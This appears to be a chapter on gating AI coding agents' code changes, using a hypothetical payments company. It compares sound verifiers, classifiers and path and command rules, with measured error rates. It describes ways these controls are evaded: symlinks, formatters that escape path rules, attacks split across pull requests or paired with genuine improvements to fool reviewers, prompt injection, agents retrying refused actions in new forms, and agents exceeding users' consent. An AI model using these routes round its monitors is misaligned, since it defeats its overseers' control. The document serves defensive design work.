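Pérez-Acle also ran this contest for eight checkers, each against the program built from the checker's own code, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time, but needed one step more than the limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one that refused everything. The last two were wrong because they refused a program that then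 did nothing, so a fast gate can still be sound if its owners accept false refusals.

The bound also applies only to the worst case. It does not give an average running time, and a quick check may be right about nearly all the changes people submit. But in the worst case, a check that is always correct takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

Running a program once tests it on only one set of data, and the nightly report reads different payments each night. Hamlen and colleagues show how to decide whether a program stops within 100 steps on every input. The program can read at most 100 symbols in that time, so the checker tries every sequence of 100 symbols. Even with only two possible symbols, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need roughly 40 trillion years. A gate that has to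 be both quick and sound therefore needs some restriction on the code it receives.

### The eBPF verifier

eBPF is a system for loading small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, while it is running. Engineers use it for networking, security and monitoring. A fault inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a program called the verifier examines each eBPF program first and refuses any that it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle lists it as a working example of a decidable set that leaves out some safe programs.

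The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the order in which instructions can run and rejects programs with loops or instructions that can never run. It then simulates each instruction along the possible paths through the program, recording what kind of value each register (a small storage slot in the processor) holds and the range in which that value lies.

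A program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from zero, could read past the end of the packet if the packet is too short. If the program first compares the packet's length with 14 and exits when the packet is shorter, the verifier records that 14 bytes are available on the remaining path and allows the read. Without the comparison, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet that arrives is long enough. The developer has to write the program so that the verifier can tell it is safe.

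Developers have to do extra work when the verifier refuses safe programs. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 commits from popular eBPF projects in which developers had reworked such programs. The most common remedy was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits on size and complexity. One project, a cache that needed two programs by design, ended up with seven. Its developers also had to limit how much data could be handled by programs that loop over a packet. The verifier therefore does accept some loops, despite the documentation's description.

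The study selected false refusals, so it does not show how common they are. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 refusals from developers' questions, bug reports, fixes and kernel tests. They attributed 191 to mistakes in the program and 44 to the compiler, the environment or the verifier itself. In one of the 44, the verifier accepted the same source code after the developer changed only a compiler setting, because the verdict depended on how the compiler arranged the instructions.

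Language models also struggled with these refusals. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 faulty programs, each with the verifier's log, and the models repaired between 0% and 37% of them at the first attempt. When the models instead received a message showing where the program had lost the required proof, their success rates rose by 11 to 21 percentage points. The test included none of the leading commercial models, which might do better, but a coding agent whose changes must pass a sound gate would face the same kind of task.

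The guarantee is narrower and less certain than the word "safe" suggests. According to Jia and colleagues, it covers termination and the correct use of memory, data types and kernel resources, and is meant to prevent programming errors rather than attacks. *BeePL* (2025), a formal study of eBPF safety, notes that no one had written down an exact definition of a safe program and that the verifier had accepted some unsafe ones. The guarantee also depends on the kernel translating and running approved programs correctly. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined known eBPF vulnerabilities and found that the largest share arose while programs were running, with fewer in the verifier and the translation step. Even if a gate's design is sound, errors in the software can still let harmful programs through.

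eBPF's safety properties don't cover customer records, but the payments company could apply the same method to them. Its gate would follow each path to the function that sends data and reject the change unless the code first compared the destination with a list of the company's own addresses. An agent could satisfy the gate by adding that comparison before each message. The gate would also reject code it cannot follow, such as large functions and many outside packages, and block harmless messages to outsiders, including the version of the nightly report that sent the consultant only totals.

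### Proof-carrying code

The verifier has to find a proof of safety by itself. In proof-carrying code, the author supplies the proof with the program, and the gate only checks it. Checking always finishes, because the proof is a finite list of steps and the gate tests whether each one follows from the rules. If any step fails, the gate rejects the program. The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the author, so a coding agent could write the proof.

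Checking a proof always finishes, but the search for one can go on forever, so Pérez-Acle describes the programs that have an acceptable proof as a confirmable set. According to his results, infinitely many safe programs have no acceptable proof.

For the payments service, the gate would require each change to come with a proof that the resulting code sends no customer record to an outside address. The March edit could pass because its report contained only totals, but the April edit could not, since it sent customer records outside and a correct proof system cannot prove a false statement. This gate would accept harmless changes that a ban on all outside recipients would reject.

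Ordinary development would become much slower. Someone would first have to define "customer record" and "outside" in formal terms and describe how the database and the network behave. An edit to a shared function could invalidate proofs about every report that uses it. Third-party packages would be unusable until someone wrote proofs for them. Agents would spend time writing proofs for changes that a colleague could approve at a glance, and some harmless changes would never pass because nobody found a proof.

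### Languages that cannot express every computation

The owners can also restrict the language agents write in. Many configuration files contain only settings, and some configuration languages allow simple calculations but no unlimited loops. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* explains that if the text of every program gives a limit on how long it can run, a gate can decide whether a program takes a harmful action by running it. The restriction has to reduce what programs can compute, because a rule that only prescribes their layout leaves the problem as hard as before.

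A guarantee that every run stops is also not enough by itself when a program can receive infinitely many different inputs. A settings file avoids this problem if the service reads it once and obtains a fixed set of values. The payments company could describe its reports in such a file:

```yaml
report: nightly
columns: [date, total]
recipients: [finance, consultant]
```

A gate can read this file and refuse any report that has both an outside recipient and a column of customer data. It would accept the March edit and refuse the April edit that added names to the columns. For changes in this format, the gate could be exact. Its guarantee holds only if the program that produces the reports sends only the listed columns to the listed recipients, and if the lists of outsiders and customer data are correct.

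Agents could then create and change reports freely, but nothing else. A new payment method, a correction to how the service calculates fees or a faster database query needs general-purpose code. The company would have to send that work to people or put it through another gate.

### Why a useful gate accepts harmful changes

The payments company installed coding agents to do that general-purpose work. A sound gate would refuse much of it or require extra checks and proofs, so the owners chose four rules that let most ordinary code through. They could have asked for the opposite guarantee, that the gate never refuses a harmless change. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that such a gate would accept infinitely many harmful changes. The company's gate gives neither guarantee, since it refuses spelling corrections under `deploy/` and accepts the edits that make the nightly report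 leak.

That leak happened because the owners chose to accept general-purpose code based on its paths, file types, commands and packages. No theorem about gates forced that choice, and undecidability does not explain the leak. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks the computing power to prevent a violation from one that cannot observe the relevant events. The four rules never checked the report's columns or recipients, so more computing power would not have helped. The gate that accepts only edits to comments would have rejected the April edit without checking either.

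## How well checkers of behaviour do in practice

The proofs about gates give no error rate for ordinary changes, so the owners of the payments repository could accept all of them and still want to replace their four rules with a checker of behaviour. A checker that was right 99.9% of the time might protect customer records far better than a rule about folders. Simulations and tests of existing checkers give some idea of how close anyone has come to that accuracy.

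### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle tried a simple behavioural test on programs that nobody designed to defeat it. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a small simulated machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He then applied the fixed-step test that had permitted the Goldbach program. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, meaning they would eventually perform the forbidden operation.

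With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. Raising the limit to 16 steps cut the miss rate for the 24-instruction programs to 2.9%, and 32 steps cut it to 0.2%. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and at 128 or more it missed none. At every program length, the median unsafe program first performed the forbidden operation between its second and sixth step.

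These results support the objection, because a short trial run was nearly always enough. However, random strings of instructions do not resemble software. A payment service runs for months, and some of its code may run only at the end of the financial year. Pérez-Acle warns that a different population of programs would give different rates, and notes that at any fixed limit the errors come back as programs grow longer.

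The confidentiality test ran each program once for each value of a secret and refused it if the published outputs differed. Running programs for more than 64 steps did not reduce the remaining errors. The test still wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

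However, most checkers fail when a program's author knows the checker. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built from the checkers' own code, and only the one that simulated the full run was right. The checker that simulated half the run was wrong because the program took the forbidden action two steps after the verdict.

Errors on ordinary and hostile changes need separate counts, because an error rate is an average and attackers don't choose their changes at random. A checker that is right about 10,000 ordinary changes and wrong about 10 hostile ones is still 99.9% accurate. Coding agents mostly make mistakes rather than launch attacks, but text planted in a web page can make an agent serve someone else's purpose, and an agent may retry a refused action in a different form.

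### Pattern lists, security tests and trial runs

Many static analysers search code for suspicious patterns. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on skill files, which are instructions, often with scripts, that users install to teach a coding agent a task. Skill files present the same difficulty as code changes, because harmless documentation and a hostile script can contain the same words. The test set contained 1,500 real benign files and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written by hand.

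ClawVet, a tool with 54 patterns, caught 89.3% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 50.4% of the benign ones. Cisco's SkillScanner, at its best setting without a language model, caught only 47.3% and wrongly flagged 17.4%. SkillGate's 530 patterns caught 90% and wrongly flagged 27.1%. Yang and colleagues then had a language model judge the passages that the patterns had flagged. False alarms fell to 1.13% and detection to 76.9%, because the model cleared about 20 malicious files along with some 390 benign ones. Yang and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the checker, so none of these rates applies to an attacker who has studied it.

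Security tests run the code to look for a particular weakness. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,450 working solutions that coding agents had written for features with a known history of vulnerabilities. Of these, 1,815 were vulnerable and 635 were secure. Tests written by people on the original projects rejected 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions, but also 16.7% of the secure ones. Tests that a language model generated from descriptions of possible attacks rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and 2.8% of the secure ones.

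About two thirds of the human-written tests' false refusals occurred because the tests required some detail of the original repair, so they failed solutions that were secure in another way. For example, a test might require one exact string of harmless characters when any output that a browser would not execute was safe. Although these tests ran the code, they still checked its form. Most of the human-written tests' misses came from tests that tried only one input or one path through the program.

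The detection rates probably overstate how well both sets of tests work. Wang and colleagues assumed a verdict was correct whenever the two sets agreed, so they did not count errors that both sets made. Each set also tested for a vulnerability its writers already knew about, whereas a gate has to check changes without knowing what might be wrong with them.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a checker that needs no such notice. Lily looks for backdoors, which are hidden functions that give access to anyone who knows a secret input. It runs the changed program on generated inputs for ten minutes and records which types of operating-system calls each input causes. It reports a change if some input causes a combination of call types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not produce. Across 20 trials on 432 safe commits and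 13 with backdoors, Lily caught 90% of the backdoors on average and raised false alarms on 0.2% of the safe commits. On 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases, which bundle many commits, the figures were 83% and 4.3%.

Thirteen harmful commits are a small sample, and Lily depends on harmful code making unusual system calls. The payments company's nightly report already queries a database and sends messages. Adding one recipient and one column would probably cause the same kinds of calls as before, so Lily would not flag the change.

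### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a change together with the surrounding code, so it might notice that the April edit adds names to a report that has gone to an outsider since March. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on 208 attacks they had built into ten real projects and confirmed with working exploits. When each attack arrived as a single pull request (a proposed change submitted for review), the combinations detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks. A detection counted only if the reviewer identified the weakness itself. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so we don't know how many harmless changes the same reviewers would have held up. It also did not test the strongest models available at the time.

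Splitting an attack into several pull requests left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five percentage points, since each part gave the reviewer another chance to catch it. This suggests that a reviewer with access to the whole repository handles accumulating edits better than the four rules can. Presentation mattered more. Combining each part of an attack with a genuine improvement, under a description that plausibly explained both, made detection 10 to 18 points lower than when the same parts were submitted alone, even though the final code had the same weakness.

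In one case the reviewer accurately described both halves of an attack on a login feature, but classified them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and raised no alarm. A reviewer can also correctly refuse a change for the wrong reason, and the developer may then repair the wrong thing. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 89 malicious and 50 benign pull requests that scores the verdict and the diagnosis separately.

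Adding more reviewers does not guarantee fewer errors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them told to find fault with the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a certain flaw. One test of the running software showed that the flaw did not exist.

### The classifier in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model decides whether an action may proceed, instead of the user approving each one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by November 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about actions the first flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but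 not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together 0.4%. The second stage also released some dangerous actions, which raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and from 6.6% to 17% for 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

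The classifier missed the real mistakes more often than the artificial attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite a branch's history. Analysing the command alone can't show whether the user agreed, because that depends on what they meant.

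The classifier also does not judge most code changes. In the design Anthropic describes, edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check because people can review them later. The classifier would not have checked either edit to the nightly report.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own projects. The comparison also included no harmless commands,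 so it didn't measure false refusals. Even so, the gap is too wide for owners to assume that a person clicking through requests is safer than the classifier.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, design attacks on the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

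### When harm is rare

Even a small rate of false refusals can produce many more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes to the payments repository and 10 of them are harmful. A checker that catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones would stop 9 of the 10 harmful changes, but it would also refuse about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its roughly 109 refusals would be right.

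The table below shows the same calculation with the measured rates, assuming that each checker would perform on these 10,000 changes as it did in its own study.

| Checker | Source | Harmful changes stopped, of 10 | Harmless changes refused, of 9,990 | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, on commits | Kokkonis and colleagues | 9.0 | 20 | 31% |
| Auto-mode classifier, using the real mistakes | Anthropic | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
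| SkillGate, patterns and model | Yang and colleagues | 7.7 | 113 | 6% |
| Generated security tests | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 9.9 | 280 | 3% |
| Human-written security tests | Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 9.8 | 1,668 | 0.6% |
| ClawVet, patterns only | Yang and colleagues | 8.9 | 5,035 | 0.2% |

The rows show how much the share of correct alarms depends on the proportion of harmful cases. In SkillGate's own benchmark, where one file in eleven was malicious, 87.5% of its alarms were correct. If one change in a thousand were harmful, the same error rates would make 6% of its alarms correct. The rows do not rank the checkers, because they judged different things in different studies.

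Field results show the same effect. The detector in *MalTotal* (2026) checked about 120,000 software repositories for malicious code and flagged 1,553. Manual review found 502 false alarms among these, many of them legitimate tools for remote administration or monitoring. The false alarms made up only about 0.4% of the repositories but nearly a third of the flags. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the project behind curl, a widely used download tool, ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

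### Why a rule without appeal should be predictable

When someone can overrule a checker, a false refusal delays the work by a few minutes. Nobody on the task can overrule a hard constraint during the work. If the payments company made the 90% checker a hard constraint, about 100 harmless changes would fail. This practical argument for syntactic rules does not depend on Rice's theorem. It would apply even if harm were decidable, as long as the available checkers made mistakes that nobody could foresee.

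The rule against edits under `deploy/` may well refuse more than 1% of harmless changes. But all its false refusals are in a folder that the owners chose, and a developer knows about them before writing any code. The company can plan for them by having an administrator make the edits in that folder. It can't do this for 100 refusals scattered across the repository.

A path rule also gives the same answer every time. When Yang and colleagues ran SkillGate three times on the same 1,500 benign files, it raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms. About seven files triggered an alarm in every run, and the rest varied between runs. The researchers could not rule out that the provider had updated the model during the three weeks over which they ran the tests. An owner who depends on such a model may see the gate refuse a change it accepted last week, although nobody at the company has altered anything.

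Inconsistent verdicts also weaken security. If a checker caught a harmful change 90% of the time and its verdicts were independent, the change would have a 52% chance of getting through at least once in seven submissions. A gate that uses such a checker therefore has to limit repeated attempts. Claude Code stops relying on its classifier after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

People can also read a path rule and work out what it will do with any change. Anthropic lets users read the classifier's default rules, but users can't tell from them how the model will apply them to a particular action. If the path rule refuses something it should allow, the owners can correct it and know exactly which verdicts will change. Apollo's results show that the effects of correcting a classifier are less certain.

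Not every syntactic rule is suitable. ClawVet gives repeatable results, but it would refuse half of all benign skill files because it identifies malice by vocabulary that honest authors also use. A hard rule works best where the owners can accept every refusal. Its openness is also a drawback, since anyone who can read the rule can see what it doesn't block.

### A classifier beside the rules

The owners can keep a few hard rules, run a classifier after them, and have a person hear appeals. Claude Code already works this way. Its fixed permission rules apply before the classifier, except for allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip it. If the classifier blocks too many actions, the user decides instead.

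At the payments company, the person hearing appeals would review 109 refusals instead of 10,000 changes. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of warnings from static analysers in industry, found that a language model's explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. At that speed, the 109 refusals would take about five and a half hours instead of 18. The study's best method judged 93% to 94% of warnings correctly, but its recall (the share of relevant cases it found) was below the 90% that companies expect, so some manual review was still necessary.

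The person who decides appeals may be the weak point. Since 92% of the refusals are wrong, someone who overturned every one would usually be right and would soon do so out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and the tester study suggests that many do so without looking closely. Appeals work better if they go to a colleague who sees few of them and did not ask for the change.

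Anthropic has tried to limit this risk by adding categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is stricter than an ordinary refusal but isn't a hard constraint, because the user can bypass it and a model still decides whether an action belongs to one of the categories.

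The payments company would need to run its classifier when changes enter the shared repository, since a check on the agent's commands would not examine the report's code. The classifier could compare the April edit with the recipients added in March and block the edit. The colleague who reviews the appeal could then find out who owns the new address.

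## Rules about file paths and file types

The ban on edits under `deploy/` is the easiest to predict of the payments company's four hard rules. Companies that make coding agents or host repositories offer ready-made rules of this kind, and their documentation describes what each rule covers. The documentation is good evidence of what a vendor intends and which limits it admits, but weaker evidence of how the software behaves on a given machine.

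### From a path to a verdict

A program finds a file by its path, and one file can have several paths. `deploy/settings.py` and `reports/../deploy/settings.py` lead to the same file, because `..` means the folder above. A gate therefore has to convert each path to a standard form before comparing it with anything. On Windows, for example, Claude Code turns `C:\Users\alice` into `/c/Users/alice`.

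A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another file or folder, so the same file can be reached by more than one path. Suppose the payments repository contains a link called `current` that points to the protected folder, `deploy`. An agent that edits `current/settings.py` then changes `deploy/settings.py`, even though the path it asked for doesn't contain `deploy`.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles this by checking both the path the agent requested and the path it resolves to. A deny rule applies if either path matches it. Otherwise, the rules let an edit through without a prompt only if both paths match an allow rule.

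An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, while a deny rule applies if either one matches. Otherwise, a link inside an allowed folder could extend the permission to any file on the machine, and a link with a harmless name could give access to a denied file. In Anthropic's example, the owner allows reads in the project and denies reads in `~/.ssh`, which holds login keys. A link in the project that points to a key fails the allow rule and matches the deny rule, so Claude Code blocks the read. A link could also change between the check and the edit, so Claude Code confirms when it opens the file that the path still leads to the approved place.

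Next, Claude Code compares the paths with the patterns in the owners' rules. In a pattern, `*` stands for any text within one file or folder name, and `**` can span several folders. Claude Code matches a pattern starting with `//` from the root of the file system and one starting with `~/` from the user's home folder. For a pattern starting with a single `/`, the starting folder depends on which settings file contains the rule. Any other pattern starts from the current folder.

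A path rule always gives the same result, but its owner can easily expect a different one. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` blocks `~/.claude/secrets`, even though it looks like a rule about the project's `secrets` folder. Claude Code also accepts the rule `Write(docs/**)` but never matches an edit against it, because it checks file permissions against `Edit` and `Read` rules.

When a pattern is ambiguous or faulty, Claude Code mostly errs towards refusing. A deny rule for `secrets/**` covers a `secrets` folder at any depth, while an allow rule for `src/**` covers only a top-level `src` folder. A deny rule whose path is not a usable pattern still blocks that exact path, but a faulty allow rule permits nothing.

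### Programs that open files themselves

The harness can check a path only if it can identify the path. When the agent uses a built-in tool to edit a file, the path is part of the request. Claude Code also recognises paths in some common shell commands, such as `cat` and `sed`. But Anthropic warns that the rules do not cover a Python script that opens files itself, or a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it.

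Suppose an agent runs a formatting program on the entire payments repository. The request contains the program's name, but the program's code determines which files to rewrite, perhaps including some under `deploy/`. Which files an arbitrary program will open is a question about its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to predicting them. The path rule would be exact for the editing tool but would not cover the formatter. For a restriction that covers every process, Anthropic refers owners to the sandbox, where the operating system enforces the limits.

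Codex relies on the operating system from the start. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles in which owners mark each path as readable, writable or denied for the commands that Codex runs. But Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, reports from testing that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on a computer, whatever the configuration said. The profiles were still in beta in July, so this finding may be out of date, but owners would be wise to check that Codex can't read a denied file on their own machines before relying on the rule.

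### Rules at the shared repository

A gate at the shared repository can check every path a finished change touches, regardless of which program made the edits, so the formatter's edits under `deploy/` would be visible there. But this gate acts too late to stop an agent from reading a password file or damaging files on the developer's machine.

GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, calls such gates push rulesets. A push sends commits to the shared repository. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists rules that block commits by file path, path length, file extension (such as `.exe`) or file size. The path and extension rules each take up to 200 entries. Push rulesets are available for private and internal repositories on paid plans, and they also apply to every fork (a copy of the repository that someone develops separately on GitHub).

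Administrators can let certain roles, teams or apps bypass a ruleset. A push rule is a hard constraint for everyone else, but it may not constrain an agent that pushes with an administrator's credentials.

GitHub also has a milder rule that requires approval for a change instead of refusing it. A file named CODEOWNERS assigns people or teams to path patterns, and administrators can require an owner's approval before a change to those files enters the main code. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one approval is enough even if a file has several owners. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named person does not exist or lacks access. A typing error in CODEOWNERS can therefore remove the protection, whereas a faulty deny path in Claude Code still gives at least some protection.

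The systems also disagree about exceptions. Suppose the payments company protects `deploy/` but wants agents to be able to edit the documentation in `deploy/docs/`.

| Gate | When a broad entry and a narrow one both match | Effect on `deploy/docs/` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's path rules | A denial wins over any permission | An allow rule for the subfolder has no effect |
| Codex's permission profiles | The more specific entry wins, and a denial wins a tie | A narrower entry can make the subfolder writable |
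| GitHub's code owners | The last matching line wins | A later line without an owner removes the need for an owner's approval |

A company that copies its list of paths from one system to another can therefore end up with a different rule. Giving deny rules precedence is safer when several people write rules, because nobody can accidentally allow a path that a colleague has blocked, but it makes narrow exceptions harder to write.

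### Files that programs find by their location

Path rules work best for files that programs read from a fixed location. Login software reads its keys from `~/.ssh`, and Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json`. An edit to such a file changes what the program does, while the same text saved elsewhere usually has no effect, so the file's path is a good proxy for the harm an edit could do.

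The gate's own configuration belongs to this group. An agent that could edit the rules could permit itself anything, either deliberately or while trying to fix an error. Current coding agents therefore protect some paths by default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this is meant to prevent accidental corruption of the repository's state and Claude's own configuration. The protected paths include `.git`, which stores the repository's history, `.claude`, the command line's start-up files, and the settings of several editors and package managers.

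Before writing to one of these paths, Claude Code asks the user in Manual mode and sends the write to the classifier in auto mode. It lets the write through if the user has chosen to bypass permissions. An allow rule in a settings file cannot approve the write in advance. The default protection is not a hard constraint, because the user can choose to bypass it. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to add a deny rule through managed settings.

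Codex protects fewer paths but enforces the protection through the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, including everything inside them.

CODEOWNERS needs similar protection. GitHub checks each change against the version of the file already in the main code, so an edit to CODEOWNERS cannot alter the rules for its own approval, but once merged it can alter them for later changes. GitHub therefore recommends giving CODEOWNERS an owner too. It searches three places for the file, starting with `.github/`, which it considers the most secure.

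Path rules also work well for credentials. Many projects keep passwords in a file named `.env`, and few coding tasks require an agent to read it, so a deny rule for that name blocks little legitimate work and prevents the most direct kind of leak. The rule covers only that file, so it does not help if a developer has also pasted the password into a test. Release files determine what the company publishes and under which version. Someone has to edit them for every release, so requiring an owner's approval works better than a ban.

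### What a protected file depends on

Most code does the same thing wherever it is located. Any file can import another, so a protected file's behaviour can depend on code anywhere in the repository.

Suppose the payment service saves a copy of its customer records every night. The protected file `deploy/settings.py` sets the destination by calling a function from an unprotected one:

```python
from common.addresses import archive_address

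CUSTOMER_ARCHIVE = archive_address()
```

The file `common/addresses.py` has a similar function, `image_address`, for the company's public images, which are on an outside firm's servers. A developer asks an agent to remove the duplication. The agent writes one general function and keeps the two old names, because the gate would refuse to let it update the call under `deploy/`:

```python
def storage_address(kind="images"):
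    return ADDRESSES[kind]

def image_address():
    return storage_address()

def archive_address():
    return storage_address()
```

The last line should have been `return storage_address("archive")`. Without the argument, the function returns the address for images, and after the next release the service sends every customer record to the outside firm. The gate accepts the change because `common/addresses.py` doesn't match `deploy/`. The protected file now does what the path rule was meant to prevent, although no one has edited it.

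The path rule cannot catch this mistake because it does not check the import line, though a good test or an attentive reviewer probably would. The same dependence can arise through configuration or shared data. If `archive_address` looked up the destination in a database table, any program that writes to that table could redirect the records.

In September 2026, Anthropic's list of protected paths consisted of fixed names. By late November, Anthropic had added files that matter because something protected refers to them. For example, if a user's settings file is a link, Claude Code now also protects the file it points to. The list also covers any settings file the user names when starting a session, and plugin folders from which Claude Code reloads and runs code when a file changes. Similarly, when `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex makes that folder read-only as well.

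These extensions are manageable because each reference is explicit and leads to one place. The payments company could try the same for `deploy/` by protecting every file it imports, directly or indirectly. This would still be a syntactic rule, because following import lines is mechanical. But half the repository may use `common/addresses.py`, and protecting each shared file would block more ordinary work. The list would also miss the database table and any import whose name the program computes at runtime.

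Alternatively, an administrator could write the archive's address directly into `deploy/settings.py`. The setting would then depend on nothing outside the protected folder, so the path rule would protect it properly. This would create a little duplication, which a future agent may offer to remove. Other code could still send records without checking the setting, as the nightly report does.

### What a file type leaves out

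Rules about file types have a similar weakness. A file's type describes the format of its content, but the program that reads the file determines what that content does.

Suppose a second agent continues the tidying and moves the table `ADDRESSES` out of the code into `common/addresses.csv`, a plain table that the finance staff can open as a spreadsheet. The rule against binary files rightly allows this, since anyone can read the table. But changing a destination now means editing one cell instead of code, and a reviewer may take the edit for routine data entry, even though it changes where the service sends records. The same rule blocks the company's logo, which programs only display.

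A gate's result also depends on how it identifies a file's type. GitHub's extension rule checks the end of the file's name. A gate that checks the file's first bytes is less likely to misidentify a misnamed file, but different formats can start with the same bytes. For example, a JAR file, which packages a compiled Java program, and a modern Word document are both ZIP archives and normally start with the same bytes, so the gate has to read further into the file to tell them apart.

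File size is an even cruder proxy. A 1 MB limit would keep out most large binaries and full database copies, but it would allow a list of 10,000 customers' names and email addresses, which takes up only about 500 KB at 50 characters per customer.

Type rules can still achieve a narrower aim. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) suggests using the extension rule to keep binaries such as `.exe` and `.jar` files out of a repository. Reviewers then have text they can read and compare line by line, but they still have to notice for themselves when a change replaces one cell of a table with an outside address.

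### Work that crosses a protected path

A feature often needs edits to both protected and unprotected files. If the payments company adds a new payment provider, an agent can write the code, but an administrator has to add the provider's address under `deploy/` before the feature will work. If the company required approval from code owners instead of banning the agent's edits, the agent could submit everything together and wait for one approval. The owners could review the complete change, but they would have to be available whenever someone needed them.

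Default protections also block harmless changes. Git saves each commit inside `.git`, which the default Codex sandbox protects, so a Codex agent cannot commit its work without permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic has made exceptions within `.claude` for the plans, temporary files and notes that an agent needs to write during ordinary work.

The inconvenience can also weaken the rule over time. Developers who are tired of waiting for an administrator have a reason to put new settings outside `deploy/`, where agents can edit them. Each decision may be sensible, but the folder then holds a shrinking share of the settings it was meant to protect. The first part of the refactoring shows a smaller version of this effect, since the agent kept `archive_address` as a separate function only because it could not edit the line that called it.

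Owners can reduce these problems with exceptions. Until August 2026, owners who found a GitHub push rule too strict had to relax it for everyone or enforce it outside GitHub, according to GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026). They can now exempt particular paths from the rules on file paths and file size, though the feature was still in public preview when GitHub announced it. GitHub's example is a ban on JAR files everywhere except in the folder for the Gradle wrapper, a small program that many Java projects store in the repository to start their build tool. The exception stops the rule from repeatedly rejecting a legitimate file in those projects. But it also checks only the path, so it accepts any JAR file in that folder, even one that isn't the genuine wrapper. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one Gradle publishes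 would show whether the file is genuine, but this would still be a syntactic rule.

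## Rules about commands

The payments company's third hard rule blocks any command that starts a named download tool. Coding agents run commands through a shell, a program that reads lines of text and starts the programs they specify. A file path identifies one file, but one line of shell text can start several programs, repeat steps and fill in values as it runs. A gate therefore has to determine which commands the text contains before it can apply the rule.

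### From text to verdict

Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 describes how Claude Code does this:

1. It splits the text at the operators that join commands, such as `&&`, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeded.
2. It strips certain wrappers from the front of each part. A wrapper is a program that runs another program under some condition, as `timeout` does when it limits the running time.
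3. It compares each part with the owner's patterns, in which `*` stands for any text.
4. If it cannot parse the text, it asks the user.

Suppose the owners allow `pytest *`, which runs a Python project's tests, and deny `curl *`. The table shows what happens to three commands in Manual mode.

| Command | How Claude Code reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `cd reports && timeout 60 pytest` | A move to a folder inside the project, which needs no approval, and `pytest`, which matches the allow rule without its wrapper | Runs without a prompt |
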